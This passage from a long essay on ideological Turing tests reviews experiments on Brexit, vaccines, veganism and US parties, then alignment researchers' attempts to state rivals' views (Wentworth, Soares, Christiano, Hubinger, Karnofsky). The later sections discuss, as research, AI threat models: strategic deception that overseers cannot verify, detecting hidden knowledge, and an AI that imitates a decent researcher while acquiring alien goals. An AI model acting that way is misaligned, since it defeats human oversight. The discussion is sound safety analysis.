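These pass rates, which count arguments rather than people, were highest on veganism (71%), lower on Brexit (about 65%) and lowest on vaccines (54%). This ranking may not reflect how well people understand their opponents, because the relative criterion set a different bar for each group. Non-vegans rated their own side's arguments at only 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan posing as a non-vegan could pass without getting anyone to agree. For someone posing as a vegan, the bar was 6. Under the absolute criterion, the average pass rate for the two sides was about 52% on veganism, about 52% on vaccines and 45% on Brexit.

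Impostors' arguments about veganism and Brexit had average ratings at most 0.26 points lower than those of the real arguments. The gap was larger on vaccines, at 0.75 points for opponents posing as supporters and 0.57 for supporters posing as opponents. People on both sides of all three topics could evidently come up with reasons their opponents would accept.

The researchers helped the writers by putting every argument in the first person and removing sarcasm and insults. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who expected to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a plain statement of the belief about magnetism. The editing kept the raters from guessing the writer's side, but it also removed contempt, which is among the things most likely to expose an impostor. In Caplan's chat room, nobody would have edited the answers.

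Brand and colleagues found that people who passed had a better opinion of their opponents. On Brexit, those who passed were only slightly more likely to reject the idea that their opponents were ignorant (41%, compared with 38% of those who failed). On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute criterion rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the shares were 58% and 56%. The larger gap may mostly reflect the difference between vegans and non-vegans, since vegans failed the absolute criterion far more often and are presumably more likely to consider their opponents immoral.

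Dawes, Singer and Lemons ran something similar to an ideological Turing test during the Vietnam War, though Brand and colleagues later believed they were the first to turn Caplan's idea into a formal measure. According to a passage by Clark McCauley that Caplan quoted on Econlib (2013), Dawes's team asked students who were "hawks" or "doves" to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves and 11 of the 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by other doves. As in the Sheffield experiment half a century later, students exaggerated their opponents' views somewhat, but many of their imitations were acceptable, and members of the same group often disagreed with each other.

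### Whether talking with opponents helped

Brand and colleagues predicted that people who often discussed a topic with opponents would be better at imitating them, and so would people who spent more time learning about the topic. The first prediction follows most directly from Collins and Evans's suggestion that people learn a rival's way of thinking through conversation, but it did not come true.

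The writers reported how often they discussed the topic with people who disagreed with them and how often they actively researched it, for example by reading articles or listening to podcasts. The answers ran from "never" to "most days". For the analysis, Brand and colleagues split the writers into those who did so at least "most months" and those who did so a few times a year or less. They then estimated how much the odds of passing differed between the two groups:

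| Topic | Frequent research | Frequent discussion with opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit | −0.50 to 0.01 | −0.75 to 0.13 |
| Covid vaccines | −0.21 to 0.39 | −0.62 to −0.03 |
| Veganism, relative criterion | −0.42 to 0.09 | −0.39 to 0.25 |
| Veganism, absolute criterion | −0.87 to −0.36 | −0.74 to −0.12 |

Each entry is an 89% credible interval, which has an 89% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The numbers are differences in log-odds, so zero means no difference and a negative number means the frequent researchers or discussers did worse. Even the most favourable value in the discussion column, 0.25, would raise the odds of passing by only 28%, lifting a pass rate of 71% to about 76%. The experiment was therefore large enough to show that a big benefit from discussion is unlikely, at least as Brand and colleagues measured discussion and passing.

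People who often discussed vaccines did worse on that topic. At face value, frequent discussion was associated with 3% to 46% lower odds of passing. Brand and colleagues summarise this result as "no evidence" that discussion predicted passing, but they had said they would treat an effect as weak only if its interval included zero, and this interval is entirely below zero. The result could still be due to chance. If neither discussion nor research made any difference, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of the first six intervals in the table excluded zero, assuming that they behave like ordinary independent confidence intervals.

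The seemingly stronger negative results for veganism under the absolute criterion probably reflect who was in each group. As Brand and colleagues point out, vegans are more likely than non-vegans to research and discuss veganism. Vegans also had the harder task under this criterion, because non-vegans seldom agreed strongly with any argument against veganism, even those from other non-vegans. Frequent discussion could therefore appear to make people worse at the test because more of those who discussed veganism often were vegans. Under the relative criterion, which allows for the non-vegans' lukewarm ratings, both intervals include zero.

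So the data show no sign that discussion with opponents helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary arguments with opponents teach people what the other side thinks. It is much weaker evidence against learning through immersion, because a single question about discussion is a poor measure of immersion.

The question measured how often people talked, but not for how long or how well. Someone who argued about Brexit with an uncle once a month was put in the same group as someone who talked with Leave voters every day, and either might not have listened. Brand and colleagues also suggest that people may have misremembered their habits, or that some frequent discussers became more polarised. The writers were not assigned to discuss anything, so those who sought out arguments may have been more partisan to begin with.

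The question also covered the wrong kind of talk. A discussion with someone who disagrees is usually closer to a debate than to the shop talk Collins learned from. A vegan who lives with omnivores hears a lot of omnivore talk over dinner, but might not count any of it as discussing veganism.

Finally, people in Britain could hardly avoid hearing about Brexit or Covid vaccines. Even those who never discussed them had probably heard the usual reasons many times, so discussing them would have added little. This may also explain why minorities had no advantage. Brand and colleagues thought vegans and vaccine opponents might do better because they hear more of the majority's views, much as blind people hear sighted people talk, but found no evidence of this. A test that asked for something less familiar than a common reason might have shown a difference.

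### Democrats and Republicans

In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols describe an experiment in which they asked for longer statements and told judges to look for fakes. In 2019, before ChatGPT could have written the answers, they randomly assigned 902 Democrats and Republicans a party and had each write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to it, so about half had to pretend. Anyone who convinced a majority of readers earned a bonus.

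Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read a mix of 16 real and fake statements from both parties and earned up to $4 for correct guesses. They performed at chance, even when telling real members of their own party from opponents posing as members. Their d′ scores, the measure of discrimination that Arsal and colleagues used with blind and sighted judges, were close to zero for every kind of statement. Readers called too many statements real, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

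The fakes also seemed just as partisan as the real statements, so the writers had neither understated nor exaggerated the other party's views. Strong partisans wrote and judged as well as people with weaker loyalties. Mastroianni and his colleagues also tried to find out whether the writers lived among people from the other party, for instance as Democrats with Republican friends or in Republican states. None of these factors changed performance by more than five percentage points. This is a second large experiment where exposure to opponents made little or no difference, although living in a Republican state is an even cruder measure of immersion than the number of discussions a person remembers.

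The real and fake statements differed in ways that people missed. A statistical program that looked for patterns in the wording classified about 70% of them correctly, and a later version that added a language model did better.

It's unclear how much credit the impostors deserve for that, because if Republicans can't recognise a real Republican from 100 words, fooling them doesn't take much knowledge of Republicans. One reader commented on Experimental History that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and doubted that writing a paragraph was very different, because a proper Turing test would let people ask for reasons and raise evidence. Another found it easy to pretend to support either party because both have principles that outsiders can quickly adopt. A third, who tried the test online, judged one statement to be real because it was long and rambling and included a very specific local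 anecdote. Those clues have more to do with how people write from memory than with politics.

Impostors did worse in Mike Yeomans's *The Straw Man Effect*, which Experimental History mentions in a footnote. People were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance reform. Support for a particular law may be harder to fake than support for a party, because a supporter has to know what the law does.

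### Arguing the other side

Pretending to hold a view may also affect the person who does it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, studied this with 203 participants from an American university. The topics included abortion, mask mandates and affirmative action. In the first sessions, 153 people debated in an anonymous chat, and in later ones, 50 people wrote essays. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to argue for their own view or the opposite one.

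Each debate paired two people who agreed with each other. One of them usually defended a position that neither held. They had 25 minutes to prepare and 25 minutes to debate. Other participants then read the chat and decided who had argued better and who was pretending. Debaters and writers could earn a bonus only by being both persuasive and believable.

Gamba and colleagues measured hostility by asking participants how warmly they felt towards people on each side of the issue, and used the lower of the two answers. Immediately after arguing the opposite view, participants felt warmer, by an average of 0.45 for the essay writers (95% interval 0.10 to 0.80) and 0.26 for the debaters (0.06 to 0.47). The original scale ran from 0 to 100, so these figures are presumably rescaled, and the direction of the change is easier to interpret than its size. At a follow-up, typically about two weeks later,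 the debaters' improvement was 0.37 (0.12 to 0.61), while the essay writers' had disappeared, at −0.15 (−0.59 to 0.30).

Gamba and colleagues conclude that debating makes the change last. That may be true, but only 13 of the people who had written essays for the opposite side answered the follow-up. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to debate or write, and the essay sessions took place in autumn 2024, around a presidential election, while the debates took place during the previous academic year. It's also unclear whether the debaters improved because they argued the opposite view. At the follow-up, those who had done so had improved by 0.21 more than those who had argued their own view, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.55, so the true difference could be zero.

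Participants' opinions changed more reliably. On a five-point scale, those who argued the opposite side moved towards it, or towards neutrality, by 0.91 points after writing and 0.61 after debating. At the follow-up, the changes were still 0.73 and 0.50. Preparing for an ideological Turing test may therefore make contestants less opposed to the view they are imitating. This would matter to anyone using the test to find out whether people can understand a view and still reject it.

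Participants whom at least two of three judges found authentic didn't become reliably warmer towards their opponents than the others did. So although Brand and colleagues found that people who passed tended to have a better opinion of their opponents, learning to pass may not improve anyone's opinion. Some people may simply be both fairer to their opponents and better at the test.

Since the debaters secretly agreed with each other, none of them heard the opposite view from someone who held it. Their opinions must have changed because of arguments they prepared themselves, looked up or heard from another person who was acting. Some used language models to prepare. The experiment is good evidence that rehearsing an opponent's case can change a person's attitude, but it can't show whether people learn how their opponents think by talking with them.

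### Why an hour of questions is harder

The impostors in these experiments faced much easier tests than the hour of live questions that Caplan had proposed, and Brand and colleagues' test was the easiest. Their raters only had to decide whether they agreed with a reason, not whether its writer was one of them. A Leave voter might well agree that Britain should make its own laws, whoever wrote the sentence. To write such a reason, an impostor needs to know the other side's slogans or common arguments, but doesn't need to be able to predict what its members would say about something new.

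Brand and colleagues defend this choice. They wanted to test whether people know the reasons their opponents commonly give, including the bad ones, not whether they could construct the best case. A one-line reason is enough to test this. The pass rates measure only this awareness, so they don't show what proportion of people could keep up an impersonation.

An impostor is more likely to slip up in a conversation that lasts an hour. One who answers like a believer 95% of the time would get through 20 unrelated questions without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Real believers give odd answers too, so a sensible judge wouldn't decide that someone is an impostor from one odd answer. But the judge can ask a follow-up question about it, and an impostor who has learned only the usual reasons may not be able to answer.

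Tests with machines provide some evidence that questioning helps. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of conversations from a Turing test and asked whether the respondent was a human or an AI. These readers were less accurate than the original interrogators, and did worse than chance overall. People trying to spot a false Republican should be at a similar disadvantage when they have to rely on someone else's questions, or on no questions at all, although the task differs from spotting a machine.

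A judge's questions can also test the wrong thing. Caplan wrote on Econlib that the best questions for making him fail would be about current events, because he doesn't follow the news, or would ask him to express a political mood. A judge could expose him with a question about a minor scandal without learning whether he understood liberals' arguments. A question about moods comes closer to testing for a missing intuition, because Caplan admitted that he could "barely fathom" some political emotions even when he could reproduce the arguments.

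The high pass rates may not apply to alignment camps, because popular political opinions are probably easier to copy than a technical worldview. Nearly everyone has heard the main reasons for supporting a party or eating meat. The groups are also huge and varied, and non-vegans didn't even agree much with their own side. A real Leave voter may have thought carefully about trade law or hardly at all, so judges have to accept a wide range of answers, including vague ones, which gives an impostor many ways to be convincing.

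A MIRI researcher's views are much more specific, and the researcher has probably spent years applying them to new results. The camp is also small, so far fewer people have heard its members work out how to interpret a new experiment.

Members of the AI camps have some advantages over the participants in these studies. Many know the technical background, and the camps have published far more about their reasons than the average voter writes down. In that respect they may resemble the vegetarians and omnivores on LessWrong, who shared so much that nobody could tell them apart. If so, prepared essays would mainly test how well the contestants had read each other's work.

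## Alignment researchers' written accounts of rival views

Alignment researchers sometimes write down what they think someone in another camp believes, and that person sometimes answers in public. Unlike in a blind test, readers know who wrote the account, and nobody poses as anyone else. The main judge is the person described, who may answer politely, hurriedly or not at all. These exchanges have one advantage over the experiments on Brexit and veganism: each account describes a single researcher with specific views, who can point to any sentence that misstates them.

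### Two programs that differ in one place

In June 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published two posts about how his view of AI differed from those of two other researchers. The first, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, defines a "delta" as one or a few small differences between two people's models of the world that account for most of their other differences. For example, the models might be computer programs that are identical except that one parameter is 5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. That parameter affects many other variables, so the two people disagree about many things. Finding the parameter would be more useful than arguing about each disagreement separately.

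Changing a delta should turn most of one person's model into the other's, whereas changing a crux need only alter one conclusion. Wentworth can check a guess at a delta by changing his own model in that one place, following the consequences, and comparing the result with what the other person says. He stresses that he isn't trying to pass anyone's ideological Turing test, since he keeps thinking in his own terms.

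He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to almost any capable mind, so a powerful AI would have concepts corresponding to most human ones. If the hypothesis is true, people could reliably translate what they mean into the AI's terms without an enormously long description. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thinking would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

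Wentworth then worked out what he would believe if the hypothesis were false. Developers couldn't give an AI human values, because it would have no way to represent them. They couldn't rely on it to follow instructions as intended either, because the meaning of the words would be lost. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever matched its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that took fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlations with human ideas. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom is reasonable in such a world. He admits that this version is exaggerated, and considers it more realistic to worry that a translation between human concepts and the AI's exists but is so long that developers would need great precision to instil it. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%.

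Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to overlap less when they concern actions, and least when they depend on how the thinker itself works. One example is "easy to understand", because nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and an AI that never experiences effort may have no such concept. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) both depend heavily on the thinker in this way.

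Wentworth's guess had been fairly accurate so far, since he had said that Yudkowsky expects alien concepts "at least in the places which matter". But Yudkowsky also doubted that current machine learning could reliably point an AI at any goal its builders chose, even if a good translation existed, and he guessed that more of the disagreement lay there. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he doesn't expect such training to work either. He puts his hopes in other methods, such as finding the search process inside a trained system and giving it a new target. He thought this doubt about training separated both of them from more optimistic researchers.

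If Wentworth is right about his own views, Yudkowsky misjudged them while correcting Wentworth's account. This can happen because a delta compares two people's views, and the person being described is an authority only on their own.

Wentworth's method also has the weakness that a writer can match a rival's pessimism for the wrong reason. Suppose a plan succeeds only if an AI's concepts can be translated and its builders can aim it at them. Someone who gives each step an independent 50% chance gives the plan a 25% chance. Lowering either step to 2% brings the total down to 1%, so a writer who knows only that a rival expects 1% could change the wrong step. The writer could find the mistake by asking what the rival would expect if someone invented a perfect way to aim an AI. A rival who worried about translation would still give the plan only 2%, while one who worried about aiming would give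 it 50%. Yudkowsky's comment provided something like this test, which Wentworth could not have got by checking that both models predicted doom.

### Easy to check, or easier than doing it yourself

Wentworth's second subject was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people can use AI systems to help align later ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano thinks it is generally easy to check whether a solution is good. He acknowledged that Christiano's own summary is "verification is easier than generation", but thought the underlying intuition was stronger than that.

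He thought this difference shaped people's expectations about many things, from household products to AI research. He expected that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a water bottle, he would find that it made his life worse in some way he had never noticed. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He thought alignment research done by AI would have the same problem, because the people who commissioned it wouldn't know what to look for. Someone who thinks checking is easy would expect good products, tolerably efficient large organisations and useful research from AI. They would also expect few big improvements to remain undiscovered, and therefore smoother progress once AI starts to improve its own algorithms.

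The same difference would explain Christiano's interest in a scheme called HCH, in which a person does a little work on a question and delegates parts of it to AIs, which do the same with smaller parts. If delegation works once, it may work repeatedly. Wentworth's response to HCH is "to run away screaming". He put the probability that Christiano is right about the delta at approximately zero.

Christiano didn't reply in the comments, possibly because he had recently taken a job in the US government. The forum's curator, who promoted the post and thought it fairly accurate, invited a response from the other side, for example from ARC. A commenter whom others called Mark answered that the post was "not a good characterization of Paul's views". According to Mark, Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy, and is careful about hiring because it is hard to tell whether someone is good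 at their job.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher who shares much of Christiano's outlook, identified the error more exactly. The usual claim is that checking work is easier than producing it, while Wentworth's version says that checking is easy. If a complicated program takes six months to write and a week to review, checking it is much easier than writing it, but a reviewer could still miss a serious fault. Shah therefore thought hidden defects in his refrigerator would matter to the usual claim only if building a better one from scratch were easier than noticing them.

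Shah also said that his support for using AI in alignment research didn't depend much on the AIs' work being easy to check. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align the next ones, which will be four times as smart as people. If the first AIs are aligned, their help should improve the odds of success. If they aren't, people have already failed, and insisting on human-only research probably won't save them. This argument assumes that AI progresses without huge jumps. On large organisations, Shah observed only that they often do better than small ones.

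Wentworth replied to Mark that a single property is enough to cause trouble if people must verify it to survive but can't, and gave strategic deception as an example. This is a reasonable defence of his own pessimism, but it doesn't make his description of Christiano more accurate.

Mark and Shah, who are both close to Christiano's position, rejected the account of it, though neither is Christiano and Mark said he would rather answer questions about his own views. The curator, who had found the account convincing, then thought it more likely that promoting it had been a mistake. In Libresco's contests, too, people who didn't hold a view were poor judges of whether someone had captured it.

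Wentworth and Christiano had argued in public before, at one point about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are badly designed. Wentworth cited that argument to illustrate their different outlooks, but Shah said that from his and Christiano's perspective it had very little bearing on alignment.

One critic in the comments thought the Yudkowsky post gave readers a clearer lesson because the difference it proposed was related to Wentworth's own research on natural abstraction. Wentworth's expertise helped him draw out the consequences, but it may also have made him more likely to look for the disagreement in the subject he knew best, as anyone might.

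### Imagined conversations

In a July 2022 post, Soares argued that most alignment plans ignore a problem he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. He went through about a dozen plans, mostly by writing short imaginary conversations between himself and the researcher behind each plan.

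Soares warned that he was probably getting the plans wrong, and labelled one figure a "fairly straw version" of people like Shah and Richard Ngo. He showed a few of the conversations to the people concerned, but this slowed publication so much that he skipped most of the others. He also admitted that he put less effort into passing their ideological Turing tests than would be virtuous. Several of the researchers then replied with differing complaints.

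Some said Soares had misunderstood the purpose of their work. He had presented truthful AI as a proposal to train systems to tell the truth and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. A researcher who was the main author of the alignment appendix to a paper on truthful AI replied that truthfulness was never meant as a plan for solving the central problems. According to the appendix, work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties as alignment. The dispute arose even though Soares had argued in person with Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the plan's supporters.

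Wentworth, one of the researchers described, had a different complaint. His imaginary counterpart says that he now works mostly on describing human values. The real Wentworth replied that this had come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky, and that he had never spent much time on it. He was mostly studying how AI systems represent abstractions, which is close to the work Soares had praised him for. People who heard his casual remark, or heard about it, misunderstood his research because they didn't know how little the remark mattered to him.

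Shah and Ngo mainly corrected the emphasis. Shah agreed that his plans didn't engage much with a sharp left turn, because he considered one unlikely. But where the imaginary researcher says to train the system and "hope for the best", Shah would give human overseers as much help as possible in finding problems in what a system does and how it reasons. Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right, and wanted to change "I don't see why you're worried" to "I don't see why you're so confident". This change matters because the original wording could imply that Ngo had missed the argument, when someone who gives it 20% has probably understood it and found it less convincing.

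Christiano wrote the longest reply. Soares had criticised ARC's work on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to train a reporter that reveals what an AI knows. He worried that the AI's thinking would suddenly change in ways the reporter couldn't follow. One of Christiano's colleagues said the description of the project was inaccurate, since ARC did not expect to detect deception by asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. Christiano objected more to the criticism's vagueness. He listed four ways an AI might gain abilities other than directly through training, such as searching for better strategies internally or choosing better ways to think. He explained why he didn't see any of them as fatal to his approach, and asked which one Soares had in mind.

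Christiano, who elsewhere charged that Yudkowsky could not pass an ideological Turing test, suspected that he himself understood Yudkowsky and Soares better than almost anyone else outside MIRI. Yet after years around its researchers, he still couldn't tell why they were so sure about this point. He blamed their habit of reasoning in private, which meant that others saw only "the vague intuitions that result". In Collins's terms, outsiders had missed the shop talk. Christiano concluded that the intuitions were probably wrong, the opposite of what MIRI's researchers might prefer him to conclude.

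Wentworth joined the same discussion and restated Christiano's method in what he called an uncharitable way. In his version, Christiano assumed that describing the problem concretely was never the hard part, and so would miss anything that nobody could yet describe. Christiano said this misread the word "concrete", since he required only a specific story of how a proposed method would fail, not a formal definition. ARC collects such stories, tries to fix the failures, and looks for patterns among them. Christiano compared this to a cryptographer who tries to prevent messages from being intercepted while a critic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth answered, "This was a good reply, I basically buy it."

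A deliberately unkind summary led to a clear correction and some agreement within a few messages, but it covered only how Christiano does research. Two years later, Wentworth's account of why Christiano expects delegation to work still seemed wrong to people close to him.

### When the subject saw a draft

Soares took more care with Stuart Armstrong's views. He couldn't understand them from Armstrong's published writing, so he showed the section to Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. At their request, he quoted them instead of inventing a conversation.

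Armstrong wants an AI to update its goals as its picture of the world becomes more complicated. In his example, an AI is trained on images in which happy faces always appear with one written word and sad faces with another, so it can learn the labels by reading either the faces or the words. When it later meets a smiling face with the word "SAD" on it, it should notice that its training fits at least two different goals. After quoting several paragraphs from Armstrong, Soares summarised the proposal as a wish for good behaviour to carry over along with abilities, plus a method for making image classifiers ask people about ambiguous pictures. Armstrong replied that he had apparently failed to communicate again. He said that asking people was a minor part that he had repeatedly tried to play down, and that the important part was getting the AI to generate possible extensions of its goals, including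 some that humans would survive, and then choose safely among them.

Armstrong had been able to check his own words in the draft, but the error was in the interpretation that followed them, which he may not have seen in advance. Soares said that with more time he would have liked to revise every conversation until he could pass everyone's ideological Turing test, but the delay over this one section convinced him that doing so wasn't worth it.

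Evan Hubinger had more success with a single subject. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes the thinking of Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger likes to collect the viewpoints of people he respects until he can think from each one's perspective, and he wanted to help others think from Olah's. Olah had written down little of this material himself. The post came out of "lots of back-and-forth" between them, although Hubinger warned that everything in it was his own interpretation.

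Olah's most distinctive belief was that people could completely understand a neural network with enough work. He imagined turning it into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He expected networks to become easier to understand as they approached human ability, because weak ones rely on confused concepts. Once they went far beyond human ability, he expected them to become harder to understand again. Developers could use this understanding to catch faults before releasing a system. His team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example to label any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle, and another had to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah also hoped that people might learn about the world by examining what a network had learned, without letting it act. Hubinger kept his own additions separate, such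 as his suggestion that AI-assisted overseers might still understand networks beyond human level.

In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He asked readers to credit his colleagues for many of the ideas and not to assume that those colleagues all agreed with him.

The same comments contain something close to a test with an unprepared question. A reader asked whether better understanding of networks might be dangerous if it let developers build a general AI they couldn't otherwise have built, without letting them align it. Hubinger answered first, pointing out that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so developers could probably also produce it without understanding it. He added that research like Olah's might at least make the quickest route safer. Olah then said that designing networks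 by understanding them was still so far behind trial and error that the safety benefits of understanding should arrive well before it sped up AI progress. He would be more cautious if that changed. Olah didn't correct anything Hubinger had said, but Hubinger hadn't given the argument that seemed to weigh most with Olah, even after their long conversations.

In a later review, Daniel Filan took Olah's comment as proof that the summary was good, but he still wasn't persuaded by the view it described. He thought the view relied on trusting researchers who were optimistic that the work would succeed. For example, people had learned a lot from watching computer programs play Go, but as far as he knew, they had learned nothing new about the game by looking inside the programs.

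### Karnofsky and Soares on imitating a researcher

The most thorough account is Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which grew out of critical comments Soares made in late 2022 on some of Karnofsky's drafts about AI risk. Soares later published his notes as *Truth and Advantage*, which also records Karnofsky's reaction that the issues they ended up discussing were "kinda orthogonal" to the point of his draft. Karnofsky wanted to understand them anyway, and the two had a long exchange on Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary, which they revised until both were reasonably happy with it. They probably spent more time on the summary than on the exchange.

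The disagreement is about whether an AI could do important alignment research without becoming dangerous. Soares thinks such research requires habits that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, removing obstacles and reconsidering what one is really trying to do. He expects a system to learn these habits well before it learns to reliably avoid actions its developers would obviously object to, such as releasing a bioweapon.

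Karnofsky chose a mild case to test this. In it, developers train a model about 1,000 times as large as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to predict text. They then give it roughly ten rounds of further training to make it act exactly like an alignment researcher named Alice. Both men agree that a perfect imitation would be safe.

Soares expects the imitation to go wrong once the model has to learn more than simple patterns. At first it can predict Alice from facts such as that her favourite colour is blue, and that when she finishes examining one neuron in a network she moves on to the next. These patterns no longer help when she has examined every neuron and has to decide what to do. A model that has learned nothing deeper will do something pointless, such as examine the first neuron again. To succeed, it must have learned to identify the purpose of the work and the obstacles to it. In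 new situations, those habits may lead it to reconsider its goals and end up with strange ones.

Alice's decency is harder for a model to learn, because the text about her contains less evidence of it. She doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, since that would be a bad way to achieve their goal. A model could therefore predict Alice's ordinary behaviour correctly without learning which kind of person she is.

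Karnofsky's summary includes Soares's verdict on each main part. Soares "broadly" endorsed the account of his argument, though he would have chosen different words, and wrote several clarifying notes. He was about 85% confident in the argument. Karnofsky thought it much less likely to be right, at least for some kinds of training. He suspected that an AI could do excellent alignment research while being fairly stupid in other ways and not reflecting much on its goals, and that a realistic amount of training might prevent obviously terrible actions.

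Karnofsky and Soares also discussed what would change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if an AI became the main contributor to a respectable alignment paper without showing the dangerous habits. Karnofsky would reconsider his own view if AI became a lead author of interesting papers in other sciences but nothing similar happened in alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear answer, because people often see promise in alignment work that he considers hopeless. They could therefore still disagree about whether even a well-stated prediction had come true.

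Karnofsky asked Soares where his confidence came from. Soares described a game in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and the other names something in its training that would have prevented it. He had played both sides in his head many times, and the game kept ending badly for the AI's developers. "i suspect that this is a frustrating answer", he wrote. Karnofsky said he imagined Soares thinking through the training process in more mechanical detail than Karnofsky himself could easily picture, and Soares endorsed that description too.

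This account comes as close as any of them to describing a missing intuition. Karnofsky could state the conclusion, the reasons for it and the mental exercise behind it, but the exercise didn't give him the same confidence. He trusted his own judgement because he didn't believe Soares had thought the question through as well as Soares supposed, and because he had a different picture of how creative research works. He also thought several machine learning researchers, including Christiano, had understood the intuition and rejected it, though he wouldn't have been surprised to learn that they had misunderstood it.

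The exchange changed Karnofsky's mind somewhat. He hadn't understood this argument before and found it much more reasonable than the one he had associated with such views. He came to see it as a plausible way for alignment to turn out very hard, though he wasn't sure his overall estimate of the danger had moved.

### Talking, checking and who gets to answer

| Account | Contact beforehand | Seen by the subject before publication | Response |
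|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger on Olah | Long discussions for the purpose | Apparently helped to shape it | "Pretty accurate" |
| Karnofsky on Soares | Long written exchange | Yes, in full | "Broadly" endorsed |
| Soares on Armstrong | Emails | At least a draft | Main idea missed |
| Soares on Shah and Ngo | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly changes of emphasis |
| Soares on Wentworth | Unclear | Unclear | Wrong about his main work |
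| Soares on ARC's project | Discussion with a researcher | Unclear | Inaccurate or too vague |
| Soares on truthful AI | Argument in person | Unclear | Mistook its purpose |
| Wentworth on Yudkowsky | At least one conversation | Unclear | Partly right, main disagreement elsewhere |
| Wentworth on Christiano | Public debates | Unclear | No reply, rejected by two people with similar views |

Hubinger's and Karnofsky's accounts did best. Both came out of long, dedicated exchanges that gave their subjects something to correct. Contact alone did not ensure accuracy. Soares had argued with Cotton-Barratt in person and Wentworth had debated Christiano, but neither conversation was meant to produce a description that the other person would accept. Karnofsky notes that trying to state a position briefly is a good way to expose misunderstandings, which may explain why his summary took so long.

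Checking a draft is a flawed test of the writer's understanding because the checker may also edit it. Soares edited the summary, so he was partly approving his own wording, and the finished post doesn't show how much Karnofsky would have got right alone. Armstrong's case suggests that a quick check may not be enough either. He and his colleague supplied the quotations, but the reader they supplied them for still drew the wrong lesson.

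The successful accounts also differ from the others in length and aim. Hubinger and Karnofsky each devoted a long post to one person, while Soares gave some researchers only a few lines. Hubinger wanted readers to appreciate Olah's view, and Soares wanted to show that most plans missed the main problem. A writer who sets out to criticize a view may notice only the parts that bear on the criticism. Karnofsky satisfied his subject despite disagreeing with him, so a writer doesn't have to share a view to describe it to its holder's satisfaction. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of length, purpose and checking.

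Selection bias also weakens the comparison. Researchers who agree to months of correspondence probably already respect each other and write clearly, and they may publish nothing if they never settle on a description, so readers see more of the successes than the failures. When accounts are written without the subject's help, the failures are more visible, because people are more likely to comment when something annoys them. Many of the researchers Soares discussed have no recorded reply. Some may have found nothing worth correcting, while others may not have read the post or had time to answer.

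A subject's approval doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Olah and Soares could confirm that a summary matched their understanding of their own views, but people can be wrong about which considerations drive their judgements. They may also accept a fair summary that leaves out what they take for granted. Hubinger's exchange with the reader in the comments was more informative than Olah's general praise, because it showed which reason Hubinger could supply himself and which he still needed from Olah. Researchers could get a similar check, without anyone impersonating a rival, if they kept the author's first draft and asked the subject to mark every error before the two discussed it.

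## Long conversations and debates between opposed researchers

In conversation, a speaker can correct a misunderstanding before the listener builds on it. MIRI arranged long conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who were more hopeful about AI, and published them almost unedited as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. They are the fullest public record of someone trying to pass on an intuition about AI by talking. Unlike Karnofsky's finished summary of Soares's views, the MIRI logs include the listeners' first attempts to restate what they heard, along with the corrections.

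### How the conversations worked

Ngo and Yudkowsky held the first conversation by text on Discord, for nearly seven hours over two days in September, while Soares moderated and a few colleagues watched. After each session Ngo wrote a summary of both positions in a shared document, where Yudkowsky objected to particular phrases. Soares then added his own summary. Before publishing, MIRI fixed typos, reordered some messages and removed a few names, but cut nothing of substance.

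Ngo arrived with questions and Yudkowsky with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, so some of Yudkowsky's answers look evasive, as he later admitted. He also asked readers not to call anything he said his "main" argument, because he chooses his arguments to suit the listener. In earlier years, for example, he mostly had to argue that superintelligence was possible at all. This makes it harder to trace a disagreement to a single delta, as Wentworth hopes to do, because the subject a person talks about most may only be the one where listeners keep objecting.

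### The work itself

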